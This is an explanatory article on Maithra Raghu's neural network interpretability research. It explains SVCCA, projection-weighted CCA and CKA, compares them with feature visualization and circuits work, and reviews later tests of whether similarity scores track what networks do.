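# Maithra Raghu's place in early neural network interpretability research

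## Comparing whole layers with SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, 2017–2018

Neural network interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a single number. Training changes the weights until the network performs a task well, such as sorting photographs into classes. A trained network may have millions of weights, and people cannot tell what it responds to by reading them.

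Maithra Raghu and her co-authors developed population-level methods, which analyze all the neurons of a layer together, and used them from 2017 to 2021 to compare layers within and between networks. Many other early researchers studied neurons one at a time, for example through feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Raghu was a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, from 2015 to 2022, and completed a PhD at Cornell University in 2020 under the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. She co-founded the company Samaya AI, in 2022 according to Fortune (2025), and is now its chief executive.

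The methods describe a neuron by its outputs over a set of inputs. Raghu (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, a post on Google's research blog, gives the example of a network that receives 50 images. Each neuron produces 50 numbers, one per image, and this list is the neuron's activation vector. (Some researchers use the same term for the outputs of all neurons on one input.) A layer's representation is the set of activations of all its neurons over the same inputs, like a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The results therefore depend on the chosen inputs. If none of them triggers some behavior of the network, the table does not show that behavior, which matters for anyone auditing a model this way.

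### The trouble with matching neurons

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually end up about equally accurate. It is harder to tell whether they have learned the same things, because neuron 12 in one network has no special relation to neuron 12 in the other. The neurons within a layer can be reordered, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes.

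An obvious remedy is to look for each neuron's counterpart. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, each from a different random start. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They then paired neurons from the same layer of different networks by correlating their activations. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated. But in the first layer 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, and the share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, before falling to 75% in the fifth.

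When a neuron has only a poor match in another network, that network may never have learned the feature, or it may have spread the feature over several neurons. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues trained a small layer to predict each neuron of one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, much like the layer Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi had used to stitch networks together. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. They concluded that groups of neurons in different networks often represent the same information but divide it differently among individual neurons, which would make the single neuron the wrong unit of comparison.

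### How SVCCA works

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares whole layers instead of searching for partner neurons. Jason Yosinski co-wrote both papers. With m inputs, each neuron's activation vector is a point in m-dimensional space, and the paper treats a layer as the subspace that its neurons' activation vectors span. That subspace contains every direction in the layer, where a direction is any weighted combination of neurons and a single neuron is the simplest case. Comparing two layers then means measuring how well their subspaces line up.

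SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, and the method has two steps. The first is a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer, which sorts the layer's directions by how much the activations vary along them. The researchers keep the top directions that explain 99% of the variance and discard the rest, which they considered mostly noise.

The other step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. Call the two trimmed layers X and Y. CCA finds the weights a and b that make the correlation between the combined activations Xa and Yb as large as possible:

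ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds the next best pair of directions, subject to the condition that each is uncorrelated with the directions already chosen in its own layer, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. The whole series comes out of one calculation, since the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2), where the Σs are the covariances within and between the layers. Raghu and colleagues condense the c correlations into their plain average:

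SVCCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c

A score of 1 means that every direction kept in the smaller layer has an exact linear counterpart in the other layer, and a score of 0 means that none has even a partial one.

CCA gives the same answer after any invertible affine transform of either layer, meaning any rotation, stretching, mixing or shifting of its neurons that loses no information. This property suits neural networks because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that introduced the later measure CKA, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) show that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and the following weights by A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. They also point out that SVCCA keeps the property only as long as its 99% variance cutoff retains the same subspace. Stretching a low-variance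 direction far enough would lift it above the cutoff.

SVCCA uses SVD to cut directions from each layer before running CCA, because CCA alone doesn't measure how much each direction contributes. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical layer of 50 directions, which they compare with two layers of 200. Both larger layers contain the same 50 directions, but the remaining 150 are noise in one and useful in the other. CCA alone returns 50 correlations of 1 in both cases, although the small layer captures nearly everything of value in the noisy layer and only part of what is in the other. Researchers in other fields had already run CCA after SVD, as Kornblith and colleagues note, but applying the combination to the layers of deep networks was new.

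For example, suppose network A has two neurons with uncorrelated activation vectors z₁ and z₂, each with a standard deviation of 1, and network B has the neurons (z₁+z₂)/√2 and (z₁−z₂)/√2. B holds the same information as A, but each of its neurons mixes both of A's. Every neuron in A has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with every neuron in B, so someone comparing them in pairs may conclude that the networks only partly agree. CCA can combine B's neurons. Their sum divided by √2 is z₁ and their difference divided by √2 is z₂, so both canonical correlations are 1.

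If each network gains a third neuron that outputs faint noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and no relation to anything else, the canonical correlations become 1, 1 and 0. Their mean drops to 0.67, although the networks still share everything they shared before. The variance cut fixes this if it keeps 99% of the variance, as the main text of the SVCCA paper describes. Total variance in each network is 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01, and the two main directions account for 2/2.01, or 99.5%, so the cut removes the noise and the mean returns to 1. But the formula in the paper's appendix adds up singular values, which grow with the standard deviation rather than its square. By that formula, the main directions make up only 2/2.1, or 95%, so the noise neuron survives the cut and the mean stays at 0.67.

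Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image, contain so many neurons that their covariance matrices become unwieldy. Raghu and her colleagues proved that a discrete Fourier transform of each filter's output splits these matrices into small separate blocks without changing the correlations. The proof assumes that the dataset includes every shifted version of every image, but the blocks were also approximately separate on ordinary images. The smaller blocks made comparisons on ImageNet-sized networks computationally practical.

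### What the researchers found with SVCCA

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In one, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different random starts, ran SVCCA on matching layers, and then projected a layer's output onto its top few SVCCA directions without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons. Reaching that accuracy by keeping random neurons, or the most active ones, required far more neurons. Keeping the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the 20 directions themselves, which implies that each direction draws on five or more neurons on average.

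This is probably the strongest result in the paper because it does not rest on a similarity score alone. The researchers changed the network and measured its accuracy, which gave direct evidence that the directions matter to the task. They also used the finding for compression, shrinking each of a network's last five layers to 0.35 of its size with hardly any loss. The best directions for compression came from comparing a layer with the network's own final class scores rather than from comparing two networks.

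SVCCA can also compare a network with itself at two points in training. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network, for a convolutional network and a residual network (one with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers). Layers near the input settled into their final form before deeper ones, except for the very top layers. The plots also showed known features of the architectures, which is a useful check on the method. Batch normalization layers, which only rescale their input, looked almost identical to the layers before them, and the shortcuts produced a pattern of stripes.

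If early layers finish learning early, they have little need to be trained to the end. In freeze training, the researchers stopped updating each layer at a time proportional to its depth, so the third of ten layers would stop 30% of the way through training. Averaged over ten runs on CIFAR-10, this saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images. Google's notes to the released code, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the evidence as preliminary and list other architectures and learning rates as open questions. Later systems kept the idea but replaced the fixed schedule. According to *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025), Egeria uses a layer's training progress to determine when to freeze it, and SmartFRZ uses an attention mechanism to select which layers to freeze.

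In a last experiment, the researchers measured how strongly each layer of an ImageNet residual network correlated with the final score for five classes: firetruck, husky, eskimo dog and two breeds of terrier. Similarity to the firetruck score rose at a shallower depth than similarity to the dog scores, and the curves for each pair of look-alike breeds nearly coincided. The plot runs from input to output through a trained network, so it shows the depth at which each class becomes recognizable. It doesn't show when in training that happened, though Raghu's blog post describes the result as the network learning firetrucks faster. With five classes, and breeds chosen because they look alike, the experiment illustrates a possible use of the method more than it tests that use.

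### Weighting the correlations

The plain average gives every surviving direction equal weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found reason to doubt this equal weighting in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end and saw that many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had leveled off. They then took the 100 directions that were most stable by mid-training and the 100 that were least stable. The stable ones changed little for the rest of training, while the others kept drifting. Morcos and colleagues argued that the drifting directions are noise the network does not need, and that including them in the average makes networks look less alike than they are.

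Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives each canonical correlation a weight according to how much of the layer its direction accounts for. Let h_i be the i-th canonical direction's activations, scaled to unit length, and z_j the activation vector of the j-th neuron in the first layer. The raw weight is the total overlap between them:

α̃_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, z_j⟩|

Dividing these by their sum gives weights α_i that add up to 1, and the PWCCA distance between the layers is 1 − Σ_i α_i ρ_i. Because the weights come from one of the two layers, swapping the layers can change the distance.

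In the example above, with A's canonical directions taken along its own neurons, the raw weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.1. The weighted similarity is 2/2.1, or about 0.95, even with the noise neuron still included. But the first two correlations are tied at 1, so CCA could equally well pick directions halfway between A's neurons. The same formula would then give about 0.97. PWCCA therefore depends on how the neurons are oriented, and Kornblith and colleagues list it as lacking the invariance that plain CCA has. Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons, varying the number of shared directions from 20 to 199. As the share of noise grew, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA did better, and the weighted mean barely changed.

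They also trained five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and five more with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing the images, so the second group could not generalize to new ones. In early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the five trained on true labels were more alike than the five memorizers. Surprisingly, two memorizers differed from each other as much as a memorizer differed from a network trained on true labels, even though the memorizers had learned identical answers. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) suggests that there are many ways to memorize data and fewer ways to learn something that generalizes. The results fit that explanation, but they come from ten networks of one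 design, and even the networks trained on true labels were far from identical in their later layers.

Morcos and his co-authors also multiplied the number of filters in every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7, trained five networks at each size, and found that wider networks ended up more alike. Most of this effect came from training. As width grew, the distance between networks fell from 0.47 to 0.28 after training, but only from about 0.67 to 0.63 in untrained networks. Distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, and the researchers proposed that the distances alone might be used to predict a network's accuracy on new data, without a held-out set. However, the larger networks were both more accurate and more alike, so the correlation leaves open whether distance predicts accuracy among networks of the same size.

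The most suggestive experiment for an auditor compared 200 networks of the same design trained with various learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). The distances between their eighth layers sorted the networks into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates. All the networks fitted the training data about equally well and many had similar test accuracy, so the usual measures would have hidden much of the division. Morcos had earlier grouped the same kind of networks by an unrelated test, how well they withstood the deletion of filters. The two groupings agreed almost perfectly, so the clusters reflected a real difference between the networks. However, the distances do not show which features differ, and Morcos and colleagues left open what set the clusters apart.

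They also studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary, the hidden state, from each word to the next. When they compared hidden states at different positions in a text, even CCA found little similarity between positions far apart. CCA detects only linear relations, so a low score may mean that two representations have little in common or that their relation is nonlinear. The researchers favored the second explanation.

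During training, the lower layers of the recurrent networks converged before the higher ones, as they had in the image networks. In the deeper of these networks, the pattern was clear with projection weighting but changed noticeably with the unweighted mean, so the choice of average partly affected the finding. Cosine and Euclidean distance, two simpler measures, gave the same order but with more noise.

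All this work used small networks. The standard convolutional network in the 2018 paper had eleven layers and, going by its published layer sizes, about 7.8 million weights; the widest version had roughly 380 million. Current language models commonly have many billions. Two papers have since tracked how layers change during the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) tested versions with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using a different similarity measure. Only the first two layers settled before the end of training, but each later layer was further from its final state than the one below it. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also describes early layers that stabilize quickly, but finds the largest changes in the middle of the network rather than at the top. The finding that lower layers settle early therefore holds up better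 in language models than the idea that layers settle steadily from bottom to top.

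## Representation comparison beside feature visualization and circuits, 2017–2020

A similarity score measures how alike two layers are, but it doesn't show what either layer responds to. In November 2017, three weeks before Raghu's post on SVCCA, Google's research blog announced *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article that explained how to make pictures of what individual neurons respond to.

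### Making a picture of what a neuron responds to

During training, the images stay the same and the weights change. Feature visualization does the reverse: it holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The procedure starts from random noise and works out, for every pixel, whether a small change would raise or lower the activation of a chosen neuron. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and η is a small step size, each step is roughly

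x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The researchers ran 2,560 of these steps for each picture. The same procedure works for any direction in a layer, because a weighted combination of neurons also has an activation that can go up or down.

Without further constraints, optimizing an image to excite a neuron mostly produces noise, with fine patterns that excite the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah and his co-authors suppressed these patterns by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns robust to those changes remained. Stronger constraints, such as a second model trained to produce realistic images, give better-looking pictures but make it unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study.

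A simpler approach is to collect the photographs that activate a neuron most. But photographs also contain things that accompany whatever the neuron responds to, and optimization helps separate the two. A single optimized picture, however, may show only one of several things that activate the neuron. One neuron in GoogLeNet, the image classifier in the article, responds to cats, foxes and cars. Cases like this made the researchers doubt that single neurons were the right units for understanding a network. They also tried random directions, which often looked interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. They admitted they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

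SVCCA is one way to select directions, since it ranks them by how well they match across two networks. In her post, Raghu plotted the two most active neurons from each of two networks and found no clear correspondence between them. The directions within each of the top two SVCCA pairs were nearly identical, and they followed the boundaries between image classes. One pair, for instance, had negative outputs for class 8. This partly labels the directions but doesn't show what in the images produces the response. Feature visualization could help show that, and Raghu named better visualization of the aligned directions as a next step.

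### Circuits and the curve detectors

A picture of what activates a neuron does not explain how the network computes the response. By March 2020 Chris Olah had moved to OpenAI, where he and his colleagues tried to read that computation from the weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims that they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
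- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

They mainly studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which has around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, describes the project as an attempt to go through these neurons one by one.

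The curve detectors are their clearest example. These neurons sit in an early layer, and each responds to curved edges at a different angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Feature visualization produces curves, and the photographs that activate each neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. The researchers also drew artificial curves and found that the neurons responded to those near their expected angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started.

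The circuit analysis also covers the weights between neurons. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights. Where the two neurons prefer the same angle, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite angle inhibit the later neuron through negative weights. To test this explanation, the researchers used it to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

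### Different objects, different ways to be wrong

Olah and colleagues studied a few features inside one network and described them in terms a person can read. Raghu and her co-authors compared all the neurons of two layers at once, which produced a similarity score and a ranked list of unlabeled directions. Their calculation covers a whole network without anyone having to inspect individual neurons. The circuits researchers spent thousands of hours looking at neurons, and they conceded that claims about circuits are much narrower in scope than claims about a model's behavior.

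Claims about circuits are easier to refute than claims based on similarity scores. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights, and a failed prediction counts against the explanation. A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't imply any such prediction, although claims based on such scores can still be refuted. Raghu and colleagues reduced a layer of 512 neurons to 25 directions and concluded that those directions held most of what the network needed. A collapse in accuracy would have refuted that conclusion, but no result of the experiment could have shown what the directions represented.

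Both programs treat directions as more general than neurons. The useful directions that SVCCA found were spread over five or more neurons on average, and *Zoom In* describes a case that looks similar. One InceptionV1 neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe that it saves neurons. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for a vast number that are almost at right angles. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

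The SVCCA experiment and the work on superposition in InceptionV1 may not describe the same phenomenon. CCA compares two layers and returns at most as many directions as the smaller one has neurons. If features outnumber neurons, it can't give each feature its own direction, and a direction it returns may well blend several features. The SVCCA experiment also suggested that the layer had far more neurons than it needed, whereas superposition is thought to arise because neurons are scarce. Different tasks may explain some of this difference. The SVCCA network had to sort small images into ten classes, while InceptionV1 had to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog alone.

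These lines of research also had people in common. Jason Yosinski, who co-wrote the SVCCA paper, had also worked on feature visualization with Anh Nguyen and Jeff Clune. *Feature Visualization* describes one of their methods, which starts the optimization from varied photographs to reveal the different things that activate one neuron. The acknowledgments of *Zoom In* thank Yosinski and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another SVCCA co-author.

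### Deleting neurons

If researchers concentrate on the neurons they can interpret, it matters whether the network depends on those neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at DeepMind. Ari Morcos, the lead author, also worked with Raghu on projection-weighted CCA. The researchers first measured how strongly each neuron favors one class of images:

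selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favorite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time by fixing their output at zero, and measured how much worse the network became. (In convolutional networks, they deleted the whole output of a filter.)

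Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so more selective filters tended to matter less. In an ImageNet network, deleting selective filters did no more damage than deleting others. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) told general readers that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones. According to the paper, methods that search for the best input for a single neuron "may be misleading".

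That warning goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. The experiment measured selectivity for classes, but neurons can also respond to features such as curves. Curves appear in pictures of almost everything, so a curve detector would probably have low class selectivity and count as confusing in this test, although curve detectors are among the best understood neurons in InceptionV1. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also picks up neurons that carry information about several classes. But they did not measure selectivity for features, and they left open whether their findings would extend to it. The experiment is good evidence against judging a network by its class-selective neurons, such as those that respond to cats, but weaker evidence against feature visualization in general.

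They also deleted filters cumulatively, in random order, and tracked how fast accuracy fell. Networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labeled images, the five that generalized best withstood deletion better than the five that generalized worst. However, the 200 networks fell into groups rather than a smooth range. The researchers thought this might only reflect a limited set of solutions that training tends to reach. The later CCA paper by Morcos and colleagues supports that reading, since comparing whole layers divided the networks in almost the same way.

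### Where Raghu placed her methods

*A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020), which Raghu wrote with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, groups representation comparison with feature visualization. The survey divides interpretability methods into two broad classes. Methods in the first class determine which parts of a single input, such as regions of a photograph, mattered most for the network's output. Methods in the second, "Model Inspection and Representational Analysis", use many inputs to find out what parts of a trained network have learned. This second class includes feature visualization, CCA and the kernel-based comparison behind CKA.

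The survey is for scientists who want to understand their data, not only make predictions. One of its examples is a machine translation study in which researchers compared a network's representations of different languages and found that they clustered into the known language families. The similarity scores led to a meaningful result, but only because the researchers already knew which language each representation came from. Raghu and Schmidt also caution that a complete step-by-step explanation of a network's decisions is often not achievable. The circuits researchers hoped to explain small circuits fully and build up from them to statements about whole models.

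Raghu's stated reasons for wanting interpretability were largely practical. In her 2017 post, she listed known failures of neural networks: small changes to an input can fool them, they can forget old tasks while learning new ones, and generative models can get stuck producing too little variety. She considered interpretation critical for building better and more robust systems. The abstract of her talk at New York University on March 6, 2020, *Insights from Deep Representations for Machine Learning Systems and Human Collaborations*, similarly describes the design of machine learning systems as laborious, expensive and opaque, which sometimes leads to catastrophic failures and makes it harder for the systems to work with human experts in fields such as healthcare. To address this, she developed tools for the "quantitative analysis" of hidden layers, which could also make training more efficient.

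*Zoom In* appeared four days after that talk and proposed a different model of what interpretability should be. Olah and colleagues compared interpretability research to biology, where a careful drawing of a cell can be a discovery even without measurements.

### Correlated features and universality

The circuits researchers needed comparisons between networks for their third claim, universality. They cite *Convergent Learning*, SVCCA and CKA as evidence that different networks learn similar things, but call this evidence "highly suggestive" rather than definitive, because two features can be highly correlated and still differ in important ways. For example, a neuron for fur texture in one network might correlate with a sophisticated detector for dog bodies in another.

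For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images show dogs. A dog-body neuron in one network is active on exactly those 100, and a fur-texture neuron in another network is active on the same 100 and on ten pictures of other furry things. Their correlation is 0.95, so CCA would score them as nearly the same. If someone adds 100 pictures of fur rugs without dogs, the correlation drops to 0.65. The right images can therefore expose the difference, but whoever chooses them must already suspect what it might be, and an auditor looking for an unknown property of a model has no such suspicion.

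The confusion also occurs in practice, including in feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, one GoogLeNet neuron seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because the optimized picture contained eyes and a downward curve. The researchers then generated several pictures that were required to differ, and some had no eyes. They concluded that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The researchers could correct the misleading first picture by making more pictures and checking them against photographs, whereas a similarity score alone doesn't indicate what to check.

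Olah and colleagues set a higher standard for universality. Researchers would have to characterize several features, then show that the same features form in many models and that the same weights connect them. Olah and colleagues had not met this standard and described their own evidence as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in several families of image networks, including some trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. These are all simple features from early layers, where representation comparison had also found the most agreement. When Raghu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a residual network, the lower layers were noticeably similar and the higher layers progressively less so. By 2020, both lines of work supported universality much better for simple visual features than for the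 complex ones deeper in a network.

If universality proved false, circuits research could continue, but it might have to focus on a few important models. Representation comparison also had an open question, which Morcos and colleagues had stated at the end of their 2018 CCA paper. The directions that different networks share are enough for a network to do its task, but nobody knew what made those directions special.

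## CKA, Raghu's later studies and tests of the measures, 2019–2026

In 2019 Simon Kornblith and three colleagues at Google Brain argued that CCA was a poor basis for comparing neural networks, and proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Raghu commented on their manuscript. From 2020 she used CKA in her own studies, most of which Kornblith co-authored.

### The case against CCA

Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that ignores invertible linear changes to a layer, as CCA does, cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Suppose a layer of 50 neurons receives 50 images, and no neuron's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Weighted combinations of the 50 neurons can then reproduce any list of 50 numbers, including the activations of any neuron in another network on those images. CCA therefore finds a perfect correlation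 for every direction and gives the layer a score of 1 against anything, even random noise. More inputs would solve the problem, but some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are images in the whole training set.

They also objected that CCA ignores how much each direction varies, which is informative. Networks trained from different random starts tend to develop similar high-variance directions, and the distances between inputs depend mainly on these. Yet CCA gives two networks the same score whether they share only their high-variance directions or only their low-variance ones.

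CKA compares inputs instead of neurons. For each layer, it starts from a table of how alike every pair of inputs is, and then measures how well the two layers' tables agree. If X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with each neuron's mean subtracted, the most common version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if someone reorders or rotates the neurons of a layer, or multiplies all of them by the same number, but not if someone stretches a single direction. In effect, CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it explains.

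The two-neuron networks from the SVCCA example have a CKA of 1, because network B is a rotation of network A. Adding the faint noise neurons lowers the CKA only to 0.99995, whereas it lowered the mean canonical correlation to 0.67. But if one of A's main neurons becomes ten times larger, the CKA between the old and new versions of A is 0.71, while CCA still gives 1. A hundred copies of that neuron would have the same effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that networks can match exactly in a weaker sense without having a high CKA, because scaling and duplication change the weights.

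Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified this layer 99.3% of the time. SVCCA scored 9.9% with the mean correlation and 15.1% with the mean squared correlation, and PWCCA scored 11.1%, about what guessing would achieve. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well. The result is strong evidence for CKA on convolutional networks, but it does not show that CCA fails everywhere.

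### Wide and deep networks

For *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith trained residual networks of up to 224 layers, and others up to ten times the standard width, with ten random starts for each design. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in a network and plotted the scores as a heatmap. In large networks, a long run of later layers had almost the same representation, a pattern that appeared on the heatmap as a bright square and that they called the block structure.

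The block structure depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. When the researchers cut the number of training images, narrower networks developed it too. Inside the block, one direction, the first principal component, accounted for most of the variance, and the layers passed it along nearly unchanged. Removing that direction almost eliminated the block structure.

The researchers ran two further tests that did not rely on CKA. They trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations, and found that accuracy hardly improved from one layer of the block to the next. They also deleted layers from the middle part of the network, where the block lay, with little loss of accuracy. Both results suggest that some of these layers were redundant.

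The block differed from one random start to the next, although layers outside it were fairly similar across networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this to a small group of images. Most images had small values along the dominant direction, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another of the same design they had white ones. When the researchers left out the 10% of images with the largest values, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

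A CKA near 1 across the block therefore mostly reflected how the layers responded to a minority of images. But the researchers argued that the block reflected a real property of the data, not noise. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the blue-background photographs did, while plain white images had a much weaker effect. The other network showed the opposite pattern. This evidence does not depend on CKA because it comes from the size of the activations. Training with a penalty on the dominant direction removed the block without reducing accuracy, which suggests that networks do not need it to perform well.

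### Forgetting and vision transformers

A network that learns a new task often loses accuracy on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu looked for the layers responsible. They trained three types of image network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and used CKA to compare each layer before and after the second task. Layers near the output changed a lot, but those near the input barely did.

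A representation can change without the network losing what it learned, so the researchers also tested the effect of freezing and resetting layers. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network still learned it about as well. After the second task, they reset groups of layers to their earlier weights. Resetting the highest layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the lowest ones. These experiments make the finding about forgetting the best supported of Raghu's CKA results. The paper also shows that weight orthogonalization, a method of preventing forgetting, allows arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers, so a low CKA in those layers would not indicate forgetting when this method is used.

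They found that two common remedies for forgetting, replaying old training data and penalizing changes to the weights, kept the higher layers more stable. Forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks interfered less, as long as the network had learned to represent them with separate features.

The last of these studies, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. A convolutional layer combines information from neighboring parts of an image, whereas a transformer's self-attention can combine information from anywhere in it. The study examined four vision transformers and two residual networks, mostly after training on JFT-300M, a very large image collection. Early and late layers had much more similar representations in the transformers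 than in the residual networks. The lower half of the 60 residual network layers in the comparison resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers.

To find causes, Raghu and colleagues then measured how far across the image each attention head, one of the parallel units of a self-attention layer, collected its information. Even the lowest layers contained both local and global heads. The more global a group of heads was, the lower its CKA with the early residual layers. Transformers trained only on the smaller ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and the larger models performed much worse. Shortcut connections explain much of the uniformity. When the researchers trained transformers without them in one block of layers, the layers before and after that block had little similarity, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network.

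### Do the scores track what networks do?

Until 2021, researchers mostly judged the measures by intuitions, such as the expectation that corresponding layers should match. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. They mainly studied BERT, a language model from Google, and included an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain.

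PWCCA was too sensitive to random initialization. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA was not sensitive enough to the removal of principal components. The researchers deleted components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two random initializations. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. The threshold was about 85% with Procrustes distance, at a probe accuracy of 70%, and about 55% with PWCCA, at a probe accuracy of 75%.

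They then measured whether larger distances between representations went with larger differences in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What varied | Test of performance | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
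| Fine-tuning start | HANS, an unfamiliar test set | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning starts | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning starts | Number stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance was never far behind the best measure on the first three tests. The HANS result is encouraging for auditors because distances computed on ordinary inputs partly predicted how models would perform on unfamiliar ones. But the stress tests show that this ability can quickly disappear. Ding and colleagues called their work a "counter-audit" and suggested that others test interpretability tools on models with planted flaws.

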